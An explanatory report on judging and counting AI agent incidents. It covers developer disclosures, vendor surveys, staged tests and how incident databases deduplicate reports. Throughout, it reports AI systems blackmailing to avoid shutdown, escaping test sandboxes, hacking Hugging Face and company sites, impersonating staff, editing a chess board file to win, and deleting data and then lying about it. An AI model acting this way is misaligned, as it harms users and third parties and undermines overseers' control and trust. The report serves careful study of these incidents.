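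The first six reports, however, would make poor advertisements. An accountant would have reason to avoid a model that invents earnings figures, and more reason to avoid one that writes itself notes about hiding mistakes.

A disclosure from earlier in the summer is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that it had taken an internal model offline after it repeatedly got round its restrictions, and reminded readers that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in mathematics. The reminder sounds like advertising, but according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company kept the disclosure off its official account because it worried that people would see it as hype. He found this concern plausible and praised OpenAI for publishing a candid report at all.

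A company can have both motives at once, and readers don't need to work out which is stronger. They can split a disclosure into its claims and ask what the company gains from each. OpenAI had little to gain by falsely admitting that its agents had taken over a wiki, so the admission is good evidence that they did. Its claims that the wiki had nothing to do with the Hugging Face breach and that its lawyers hadn't discouraged an investigation may be true, but they both protect the company and so need independent evidence.

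A company's omissions are harder to judge. OpenAI said publicly that it would prioritise reporting new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This is a sensible rule for teaching other researchers, but it means that repeated cases of a known mistake may never be reported. Anthropic has acknowledged a wider problem, writing that companies do much of their alignment testing internally and either don't publish it or publish it after significant delays.

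### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some disclosures themselves. The wiki's edits and server logs were public, so anyone could have repeated much of the researchers' work. Wikimedia could check its own records. In the test-network case, anyone with the agent's address could in principle look up its transactions, because Sepolia's ledger is public.

Anthropic went further by releasing the code for *Agentic misalignment*, its study in which models resorted to blackmail, so that other researchers could run the tests themselves.

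For the Hugging Face hack, the victim had its own logs, and METR and Redwood read transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI also says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. This is better than no outside review, but advisers who help a company check its own account are less independent than investigators who publish their own findings.

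A transcript only records what an agent did under one set of conditions, and explaining why it did so often requires running the model again under different ones. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* describes the tests researchers would run if they had unrestricted access. In one, they would tell the model that OpenAI's staff will be watching its progress closely. If it then misbehaved less, this would be evidence that it could tell what the staff didn't want. No outsider can try this without OpenAI's help, because the main model involved is internal.

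| Disclosure | Who outside the developer could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki edits | Anyone | The public edit history and server logs |
| Wikipedia edits | The Wikimedia Foundation | Its own records |
| Agents' actions in the Hugging Face hack | Hugging Face, METR and Redwood | The victim's logs and OpenAI's transcripts |
| Why the agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody without OpenAI's help | The internal model and the test environment |
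| Email scripts in the November report | Nobody without OpenAI's help | Records of the training run |

Manifold, which keeps the Agent Incident Ledger, also looked for details of each agent's setup, such as its instructions and reasoning settings. IT Brew reports that companies had not fully revealed 92% of them. Manifold sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if buyers think developers are hiding things. But its figure is easier to check than most because the incidents are public.

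The November report is still worth considering even though it can't be checked. Its basic facts are probably right, because OpenAI volunteered an unflattering story about its own training. The suspected cause is much less certain, as OpenAI says.

### Surveys by companies that sell security

Vendors also publish surveys, which produce larger numbers than any list of incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the vendor Token Security reported that 65% of organisations had been affected by agent incidents. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company operations, reported 88% for UK firms. Trellix, a cybersecurity company, reported 95%. The surveys asked different people about different things, so the three figures don't measure the same thing or show a rising trend.

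| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Cybersecurity leaders in the UK | Firms with an "agent-related security incident" in the past year | 88% |
| Trellix | 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees, in several regions | Companies that "linked" AI agents or similar systems to at least one insider incident over the past year | 95% |

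The word "linked" in the Trellix figure is broad. An insider incident involves a person, or now an AI agent, with legitimate access to a company's systems. If a careless employee caused a leak and an agent was involved somewhere along the way, the company might well count. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* points out that the 95% doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious.

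Of the 600 companies surveyed, 587 reported at least one insider incident. Among those 587, AI and other autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28% of incidents, and careless or malicious people for the other 72%. The same survey could therefore support a headline that AI is involved almost everywhere or one that people cause most of the trouble. Help Net Security's headline instead used the 78% of respondents who include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. That figure is milder than the 95%, but it measures how respondents define insider risk rather than what happened at their companies.

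IT Pro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* is based on a poll of security leaders. The article gives neither the number of people polled nor a definition of an agent-related incident, which could be anything from an agent deleting files to an attacker tricking one. More than half of the firms in the poll ran between 100 and 999 agents, and another 38% ran 1,000 or more. A typical British business has only a handful of employees and does not run hundreds of AI agents. The 88% may be accurate for heavy users of the technology, but the headline applies it to UK firms in general.

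IT Pro also reports ServiceNow's view that incidents are "surging". A single survey can't show this without an earlier figure for comparison. ServiceNow's security chief cited the summer's OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents as a warning. This makes the survey's findings seem more dramatic, but those incidents came from AI developers, while the survey asked companies that use agents.

Lower down, the same article includes a better question from Salt Labs, another security company, which asked whether respondents had observed an agent doing something that wasn't intended or authorised. That is close to what journalists mean by "rogue", and nearly half said yes. The figure is much lower than 88% or 95%, but it would still mean that unauthorised behaviour is common among the people surveyed. All these companies profit from worried customers, so their choice of question deserves suspicion, but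 that doesn't mean their respondents made the incidents up. Someone at Larkfield could truthfully have answered yes to all of these questions after losing 400 invoices, and few respondents will have seen their own incidents reported in the news.

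## Telling a test result from an accident

Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave Gemini agents an impossible task to see what they would do. The experiment went wrong, and the agents tried to hack a real website. The headline of a French Tom's Hardware article, *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, describes this as Google losing control of its AI models, but Google wasn't running the agents.

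Coverage of rogue agents includes four kinds of story, and their headlines can sound much the same:

| Kind of story | What it would look like at Larkfield | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | A consultant warns that an agent could delete the company's invoices | The US Air Force drone story of 2023 |
| Staged experiment | Testers give an agent fictional invoices and an impossible instruction, to see whether it deletes any | Anthropic's blackmail experiment |
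| Test that reached real systems | Someone connects the test to the real files by mistake, and the agent deletes 400 real invoices | Gemini's break-ins at three companies |
| Failure in ordinary use | The agent deletes 400 invoices while doing its job | The photographer's wiped drive in Greece |

A hypothetical isn't an incident, because no agent did anything. A staged experiment produces a result about a model, and the experiment counts as an incident only if it affects people or systems outside it.

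### Questions to ask about a story

A reader can start by checking whether the people, the data and the harm were each real, since some may be real when others are not. The Philadelphia police and their murder case were real, but the false tip did not harm the investigation. In the Hugging Face hack all three were real, and PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) compares the hack to a science-fiction film but notes that it happened.

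It also matters whether anyone invited the behaviour. Testers can invite it without asking for it, by setting a task with no honest solution or switching off a safeguard. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the UK's AI Security Institute had switched off filters that block malicious behaviour before its agents targeted real people on the live internet.

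Finally, a reader can check the number of trials. Without it, a headline about an AI cheating at chess could be based on one game or a hundred. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) retells an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the game in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs, or about 44. These figures come from an August 2025 revision and replace the ones that had circulated in the press.

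A failure in ordinary use rarely comes with a number of trials, because nobody counts the times the agent did its job properly.

### The US Air Force drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying the sites, and it killed the operator because the operator's refusals kept it from earning points. After further training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

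The society published this in its summary of the conference, and news outlets around the world reported it at the start of June. An Air Force spokesperson then told Insider that the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The society added the correction to its page.

In the original version, the operator existed only in a simulation, so nobody had died. According to the correction, the simulation had never been run either. Readers who took the headlines literally would have had to revise their beliefs twice, but many probably saw neither the full article nor the correction. Hamilton's account gave reason for doubt from the start because it didn't name the software or give a date or a number of trials.

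After the correction, the story is no longer evidence, but readers can still judge Hamilton's argument on its merits. He said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, because a system rewarded only for destroying targets could gain more reward by removing whoever stops it. It would be a mistake to count the story as an incident, or to conclude from the correction that badly chosen rewards are nothing to worry about. People did run the chess experiment, and it showed a milder version of the same problem.

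### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a staged experiment in which Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company and could read its emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace Claude with another AI system and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even though the emails said that the new system shared its values.

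Anthropic designed the scenario so that Claude could only resort to blackmail or accept its replacement. When it had more options, Claude strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. The agent learned from a fictional company's emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. The researchers ran it 100 times with each model. These were some of the highest rates:

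| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The 84% figure from May and the 96% figure from June came from the same Claude model in different scenarios, so the increase doesn't mean that Claude got worse within a month.

The researchers also varied the scenario to find out what caused the blackmail. When the agent faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goals and the company's, blackmail almost disappeared. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use, and that it had deliberately given the models few options.

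### One experiment, several rounds of news

The experiment was back in the news within months, when the American television programme *60 Minutes* featured it in a November 2025 report on Anthropic. The report explained that it was a test, and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when Anthropic repeated it after making changes.

In February 2026, a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussing the research spread on social media, and news sites covered it, some with headlines claiming that Claude was ready to kill to avoid a shutdown. The claim came from another scenario in the June study, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert while the executive was trapped in an overheating server room. The executive was fictional and the study was by then eight months old, but a reader could easily mistake a headline about the clip for news of a fresh experiment.

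*Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, suggested that Claude had learned the behaviour from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. TechCrunch reported this under a headline about Claude's blackmail attempts, which a reader could take to mean that Claude had been threatening customers. The article was reporting a new explanation for the attempts from the previous spring.

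In the same post, Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning that none of them ever resorted to blackmail in it. A retelling that gives the 96% without this result describes a model that Anthropic has replaced several times.

The improvement is probably real, but it's hard to tell how far it extends beyond the test. Anthropic found that training a model on scenarios very similar to the test lowered the blackmail rate without making the model behave much better elsewhere. Newer models also often write that a scenario looks like a test, and they may behave better in it for that reason. And a model can pass this test but still fail in other ways, as Haiku 4.5 did when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

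### When testers ask for an attack and the target is real

Gemini broke into three companies' websites in May 2026 during a staged exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) relays Google's explanation from The Verge: the model guessed its way into websites it thought were part of the test and stopped each time. Google considered this "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, and said that was why it had not disclosed the break-ins before The Wall Street Journal approached it.

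The explanation is plausible, since the testers had asked Gemini to hack and it hacked the wrong targets. But it still guessed the passwords of three companies that hadn't agreed to the test. An event can be an incident even if the model's conduct would have been acceptable inside the test. The headline *Google Says Gemini Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (Abdullahi, 2026) includes both the hacking and the test.

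Irregular, an Israeli security company, ran the test. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents within six months that involved tests Irregular oversaw. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed time pressure and a human error, which left the barriers around the tests misconfigured. He said the models had not subverted any safeguards.

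If he is right, these incidents are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. The four developers' reports of break-ins wouldn't be four separate signs that agents can escape from a sandbox, because the same contractor had left a way out open in each case. Lahav has an obvious interest in calling the problem simple, although he is blaming his own company, and he has given few technical details. His explanation doesn't cover the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents used a software flaw to get out.

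### The agents that probed Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when they had no legitimate way to succeed. It asked them to find the official answers to nonexistent FrontierMath problems and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number of invented problems at ten.

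Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that month, in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The organisation says that they accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs published its own account, and AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian retelling of a Bleeping Computer story about both accounts, gives the sequence:

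| Date | What the agents could use | What Epoch had agreed to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | The live website | Nothing | About 40 agents looked for passwords and private test records, and some posed as staff |
| 23 October | A copy of the website | Tests on the copy | Some agents recognised the copy and found their way to the live site |
| From 26 October | The internet | Further tests with internet access | Agents reached the live site and posed as staff again |
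| Later | A sealed environment | Not applicable | Agents disabled a fake control in all three completed runs |

The first two rows describe tests that reached real systems. On 20 October, Epoch's staff were dealing with strangers' software and did not know why it was there. On 23 October, the researchers had tried to keep the agents away from the live site, but the agents got round several barriers, one after another. The second case is stronger evidence because the barriers set a clear limit.

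The tests from 26 October are harder to classify. Epoch knew that the agents would have internet access, so these runs resemble a staged experiment on a real website. But knowing that an agent might visit the site is different from permitting it to attempt a break-in, and Epoch's count of three events appears to include this one. The runs in the sealed environment were purely staged, since the control the agents disabled was fake.

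Whether the researchers invited the behaviour is also disputable. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian account, reports that they never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, and that they left the model's built-in safeguards on. But they had given the agents a goal that no permitted action could achieve and told them to keep going. An employee with the same orders might also act foolishly, though most would eventually report that the problems didn't exist.

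Some figures in the coverage are also easy to misread. In three hours on 20 October, the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy and 487 messages to Epoch's staff through a "hotline". Epoch had set up both to watch the agents after noticing their traffic. The figures show how persistent the agents were, but they don't count attempted break-ins. The agents' more than 200 attempts to open private FrontierMath records are a better measure of what they did wrong.

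Punto Informatico reports 80 agents, while other outlets report about 40. Both figures could be right if 80 took part in the experiment and 40 of them probed the site on the first day, but Punto Informatico doesn't explain its figure.

Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch hasn't been able to confirm this independently. Even if the model was Gemini, the headline about Google losing control blames the wrong organisation, because Google did not control the experiment. According to Tom's Hardware, Trajectory Labs has acknowledged that it should have asked for Epoch's permission and used more safeguards. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

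Bleeping Computer covered the case on 16 November, so the disclosure lag was at most 27 days. The victim noticed the agents itself and both organisations published accounts, which helped.

### What a staged result is evidence of

People who run staged experiments want to find dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. Car makers crash cars on purpose for the same reason, and the tests show what happens to passengers even though engineers arranged the collision. On this view, the blackmail result showed that several leading models could form a harmful plan and carry it out without anyone suggesting it.

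Later events give this view some support. Ward argues that the behaviour seen in the chess experiment, where models pursued their objective by a route nobody meant to leave open, had reached real companies by the summer of 2026. In Trajectory Labs' staged experiment, agents used shared software storage as a message board, and Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had done much the same before the real attack on Hugging Face. The similarity makes it harder to dismiss either case as a fluke.

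The opposing view is that the scenario produces the result. Few employees find proof of a colleague's affair and news of their own dismissal in the same inbox on the same day. Language models learn from many stories, so a model given the setup for a blackmail plot may simply be continuing the story. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, did too little to rule out simpler explanations, and were too quick to see human traits in what they studied.

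The two sides disagree partly about whether models treat a scenario as real. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real situation before acting. Claude used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that Claude was only playing along with an obvious fiction, although its stated conclusion may not have determined its behaviour. The AI Security Institute, whose agents did affect the outside world, told Infosecurity Magazine that it couldn't yet be certain when its agent understood that its actions were real.

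The agents at Epoch also moved from a pretend target to a real one when they left the copy for the live site. But their task was to get official answers, which only the live site could have had.

More realistic tests would help settle the question, but they would also make accidents more likely. Bloomberg reports that Lahav and the AI Security Institute think controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. Trajectory Labs now recommends strict isolation, even for tests that have nothing to do with hacking. Isolation protects outsiders, but Trajectory Labs' own agents had recognised a copy of a website as a copy.

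A scenario's artificiality is a better reason to doubt the percentages than to doubt the behaviour. Anthropic's 96% blackmail rate could have been 40% or zero with different emails, but the model would still have been capable of blackmail. A result deserves more weight if it persists when the scenario changes, as this one partly did, and if similar behaviour occurs in situations nobody staged.

Neither view gives a frequency for ordinary use. To get one from the blackmail experiment, a reader would have to multiply 96% by the share of real tasks in which an agent learns both that it will be shut down and a secret it could use. The result would be about one case of blackmail per million tasks if that share were one in a million, and 960 if it were one in a thousand. Nobody has measured that share, and the newer Claude models' perfect scores don't measure how often they fail in situations the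 test leaves out.

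## Deciding whether two reports describe one incident

A photographer in Greece wanted Antigravity's help sorting his files, and the agent wiped his drive. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a user who told Antigravity to clear a cache of temporary files and lost a whole drive, including years of photographs and client work. The two accounts probably describe one incident, because both involve Antigravity, a wiped drive and photographs, and clearing a cache could have been one step in sorting the files. But someone who read both could reasonably count two incidents.

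### What makes two reports one incident

Two reports describe one incident if the agent or operator, action, target and time all match. Reports rarely give all four, so readers have to judge from the details available. Unusual details are the most useful. Many agents have deleted data, so two stories about a deletion may describe different incidents, but two that mention 400 missing invoices at a haulage company are almost certainly both about Larkfield, even if one leaves out the name.

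Reports of a single incident can also conflict, as they did when the reported number of agents in the Hugging Face hack changed. A conflict that no correction could explain is better evidence of two incidents. If one article says Larkfield's agent deleted invoices in March and another says it sent customers the wrong prices in June, the articles describe different incidents at the same company.

Some cases are hard even when all the facts are known:

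| Case | What is the same | What differs | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents attack Hugging Face | Operator, action, target and time | The individual agents | One |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Operator and type of action | Target | Three |
| A faulty agent deletes invoices at 200 companies (invented) | Product, action and cause | Operator, target and time | 200 |

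The 700 agents worked together on one target, so this was one incident, and 700 is a measure of its size. If each agent had attacked a different company on its own, there would have been 700 incidents, even though OpenAI launched them all for the same test.

Anthropic's three break-ins happened in one testing programme and were reported in one post, but they were separate break-ins with separate victims. They should count as three in a list of organisations an agent broke into, but might count as one in a list of faults the testers had to fix. Either is fine as long as the whole list follows the same rule.

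A single action can also have many victims. TechRadar's contributor lists a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed the same malicious software package. Publishing the package was one action, so this is one incident with 15 affected systems. It is less clear how to count the four accounts on other services that OpenAI's models entered during the Hugging Face hack. Each was a separate target and required its own break-in, but OpenAI treats them as part of the hack, which is reasonable if the agents entered them during the same operation.

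People who publish totals often don't explain how they handled such cases. TechRadar's contributor writes that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, but that his own tally of "lab reports and documented instances" is probably over 80. A single report can describe several instances. OpenAI's November report describes nine cases, so it could add one to such a tally (counting only the report), nine (counting only the cases) or ten (counting both).

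### How incident databases file reports

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, records incidents separately from the reports about them. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote that it held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident.

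Under the AI Incident Database's current rules, editors attach a report to an existing incident only if it describes the same event. They date the incident by when the event happened or, failing that, by the earliest harm, and record each report's publication date separately. The September magazine feature about Larkfield would therefore go under an incident dated 3 March, and later articles would not change that date.

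A report can also belong to more than one incident. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a Tesla on Autopilot that killed a motorcyclist in Utah in July 2022. It includes an AP story from 4 August about a federal investigation of crashes that had killed two motorcyclists. Filing that story only under the Utah crash would leave out at least one other death.

Repeated failures of one product are the hardest to file. Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular language model has millions of users, so even a small chance of a mistake can affect thousands of them. Editors could not investigate thousands of nearly identical entries. The database therefore files an incident as a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on file. The 200 companies that lost invoices could then become one incident with 199 variants. This saves work and keeps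 the connection between the cases visible, but anyone who counts only the main entries will count one failure instead of 200.

Other incidents have no clear beginning or end. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch families wrongly accused of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm came into use, and the harm to families lasted for years after the accusations. An editor could record one scandal or a separate incident for every family. The German wiki raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. It would make little sense to count each of the more than 15,000 edits as an incident, but an editor might reasonably record any later intrusion by the same agents separately.

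The OECD runs its own monitor of AI incidents, and Paeth and colleagues write that it indexes similar public reports by a different method. The totals of the two collections can't be added together, because many of the same incidents will be in both. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that such collections rely heavily or entirely on news, so how well reports can be grouped into incidents depends on how much detail the articles give. Journalists sometimes merge several incidents into one larger story and leave out the details that would separate them, as Paeth and colleagues found with disinformation campaigns.

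Both collections separate possible future harm from actual events. The OECD calls such possible harm a "hazard", and the AI Incident Database calls it an "issue". The US Air Force drone story would at most be a hazard or an issue. The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports using rules that grow over time, so its totals from different years may not be based on quite the same rules.

### The US government's definition

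On 16 October 2026, NIST (technical standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (infrastructure security), three US agencies, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. It defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the limits of the task or keep humans in charge.

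The definition resolves some disputes over what counts as an incident. It covers "one or more" agents, so a swarm can cause a single incident. The operator's limits can be "explicit or implicit", so an agent can break a limit that nobody wrote down. This answers Higgins's objection that nobody seemed to have prohibited OpenAI's agents from entering government databases, at least if an ordinary operator would have expected them to stay out. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't need an outside victim.

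"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies don't treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. TechRadar's contributor considers the exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for a developer trying to find out why its agent misbehaved, but the owner of a wiped database has lost the same data whether or not an attacker directed the agent.

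In one case from *Scheming in the wild*, a user asked an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency treasury for 4 SOL, a small amount of another cryptocurrency. The agent sent 5.2% of its token's total supply, worth about $270,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe this as manipulation by the user, which suggests that the agencies would exclude it. But the agent sent far more than the user asked for, and the excess may have been uninstructed, so two careful people could use the same definition and arrive at different totals.

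The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face hack was both, with OpenAI's agents as the source and Hugging Face's servers as the target. Someone who merged a list of control incidents with a list of cybersecurity incidents could therefore count it twice.

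A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. OpenAI's unused email scripts seem to be an example. The AI Incident Database counts events that nearly caused harm as incidents, so the scripts could raise its total without raising a total of control incidents.

The agencies' definition is more useful for deciding which events to count than for deciding how many there are, because it refers to "an occurrence" without specifying where one ends and the next begins. Anthropic's three break-ins could be one occurrence or three, and a reader still has to compare the targets and actions to choose.

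### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had to make such decisions for hundreds of posts at a time. They looked for signs of "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of an AI system's users or developers. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only in conflict with those goals, so their incidents include chatbots that lied as well as agents that deleted files. Their data came from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

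| Step | What was left | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts on X | 3,391,950 |
| Screening | Posts that might describe an incident | 183,420 |
| Scoring | Credible reports | 895 |
| Deduplication | Separate incidents | 698 |

The search found posts that mentioned AI, contained a word associated with scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model then screened the posts. The researchers told it to keep any doubtful posts because a later step would be stricter, but it still removed 94.6% of the posts it screened.

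Shaffer Shane and colleagues call all 183,420 remaining posts "incident reports", but they stress that these may not be credible. A headline that gave this figure as the number of incidents would be more than 260 times too high.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence. The researchers chose it after testing nine models on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. Its agreement with the experts' joint scores was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when unsure and to give zero to any post without a screenshot or chat link.

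Only 895 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more. A post can score 5 with partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubts about its credibility, and 516 of the final 698 incidents scored exactly 5. "Credible" means that a post passed this test, and in most cases nobody contacted the person who wrote it.

### Grouping the posts

Several of the 895 posts could be about the same event, so the researchers grouped them in three stages. In the first, software compared short summaries that a model had written of the behaviour in each post. It turned each summary into a list of numbers, one for every word and pair of neighbouring words, with more weight on terms that appeared in few other summaries. This follows the same principle as looking for unusual details. The software then calculated how similar two summaries, A and B, were:

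similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The numerator is larger when the summaries share heavily weighted terms, and the denominator corrects for their length. The result is 0 if the summaries have no terms in common and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Posts went into the same group if their average similarity was at least 0.45, which left 809 groups.

Suppose three summaries read "agent deleted invoices", "agent deleted emails" and "software wiped billing files", and every word has the same weight. The first two share two of their three words, so their similarity is about 0.67, and the software would group them even though they describe different incidents. The first and third have a similarity of 0, although both could describe Larkfield. Giving rare words such as "invoices" more weight makes the first mistake less likely but doesn't help with the second.

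The second stage was meant to catch posts that described one incident in different words. The software looked for 20 names of products and companies, such as Claude and Replit, and for types of action, such as deleting data. It merged two groups if they met three conditions:

1. They shared a product and an action.
2. All their posts fell within 60 days.
3. Their average similarity was at least 0.15.

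This produced 119 merges and left 690 groups. The list of 20 names didn't help match reports about other products. In one incident in the study, Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon's cloud division used internally, deleted and recreated an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Kiro wasn't on the list, so two differently worded posts about the outage could have stayed in separate groups.

In the third stage, the researchers reviewed the dates, products and details in every group of three or more posts. They call this review manual but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so a model apparently did at least part of the work. The review joined two groups of posts about an agent whose code had been rejected by the maintainer of a popular software project. Some posts were about the agent trying again under another name, and others were about a blog post it had published to shame the maintainer.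 The two actions were three days apart and part of the same dispute, so treating them as one incident makes sense.

The review also split two groups, one of deletions by Claude and the other of posts about Replit. The three corrections raised the total from 690 to 698.

### The five Replit posts

Replit makes a tool that writes software. The second stage had grouped five posts about it, and the reviewers turned them into five incidents. The study's own descriptions of the posts support only two:

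| Date of post | What it describes | Study's count | Recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | Replit deletes a live database with more than 1,200 executives' records during a freeze on changes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 December 2025 | A round-up of destructive actions by Replit and other agents | 1 | 0 |
| 21 December 2025 | A later report of the database deletion | 1 | 0 |
| 29 December 2025 | Replit wipes a codebase during a test run and lies about it | 1 | 1 |
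| 22 January 2026 | A follow-up report of the codebase wipe | 1 | 0 |

The round-up isn't an incident, and the researchers themselves describe two of the other posts as follow-ups. Removing these three posts lowers the study's total from 698 to 695.

The database deletion probably doesn't belong in the total either. Elsewhere in the paper, Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention a well-known Replit incident and cite a Fortune article from 23 July 2025, whose headline describes a coding tool wiping out a software company's database. The article appeared more than 11 weeks before their collection period began. If the October and December posts retell this deletion, as they appear to, only the codebase wipe is left and the total is 694.

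The posts about the codebase could also be a garbled version of the July story, but we can't tell from the study's short descriptions. If they are a version of that story, none of the five posts describes a new incident, and the total falls to 693.

At least three of the five posts, and possibly all five, were retellings counted as new incidents. Even the largest correction for this is less than 1%, which doesn't matter for a rough total and is far too small to explain the 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents that the study reports.

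The reviewers' rules help explain the mistake. Reviewers treated posts as separate incidents if the dates were weeks or months apart, or if the group covered more than 60 days. The Replit posts covered 93 days. But the rules used the dates of the posts, and people can write about a deletion long after it happened. Under a strict 60-day rule, a July post and a November post about the Hugging Face hack would count as two attacks.

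The reviewers did not always apply the limit. They kept together 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home folder, although the posts spanned 90 days. They may have had good reasons, such as a screenshot that appeared in every post. But the command involved is common, and more than one user could have lost a home folder to it. The study doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the posts describe one incident.

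The July deletion also illustrates a limit of deduplication, which is that software can match two posts only if both are in the collection. If a single post in November had retold an event from July, it would have had no earlier post to match and would have been counted as a new incident. To catch it, someone would have to search for the original disclosure, and doing that for hundreds of posts takes a lot of time. The appendix describes only the larger groups, so readers can't tell how many other incidents in the total come from a single post retelling an older event.

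Shaffer Shane and colleagues described their method in enough detail for others to find this error, and they warn that their total may be too high or too low. Few of the companies and vendors that publish counts of agent failures disclose as much.

### Six deletions that looked like one

The group of deletions by Claude had the opposite problem. The software had merged six posts because they all mentioned both Claude and deleted data, but the reviewers found that each described a different user's loss: a mobile app's folder on 27 December, a database on 30 December, about ten times as many bookmarks as the user intended to delete on 18 January, user accounts on 3 February, recorded call data on 16 February and a Downloads folder on 4 March.

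The first and last posts were 67 days apart, so the software couldn't have merged them directly under its 60-day limit, but it joined them through the posts in between. The January post was 22 days from the first and 45 days from the last, so both pairs met the limit. If A belongs with B and B belongs with C, the software groups all three, even if A and C have little in common.

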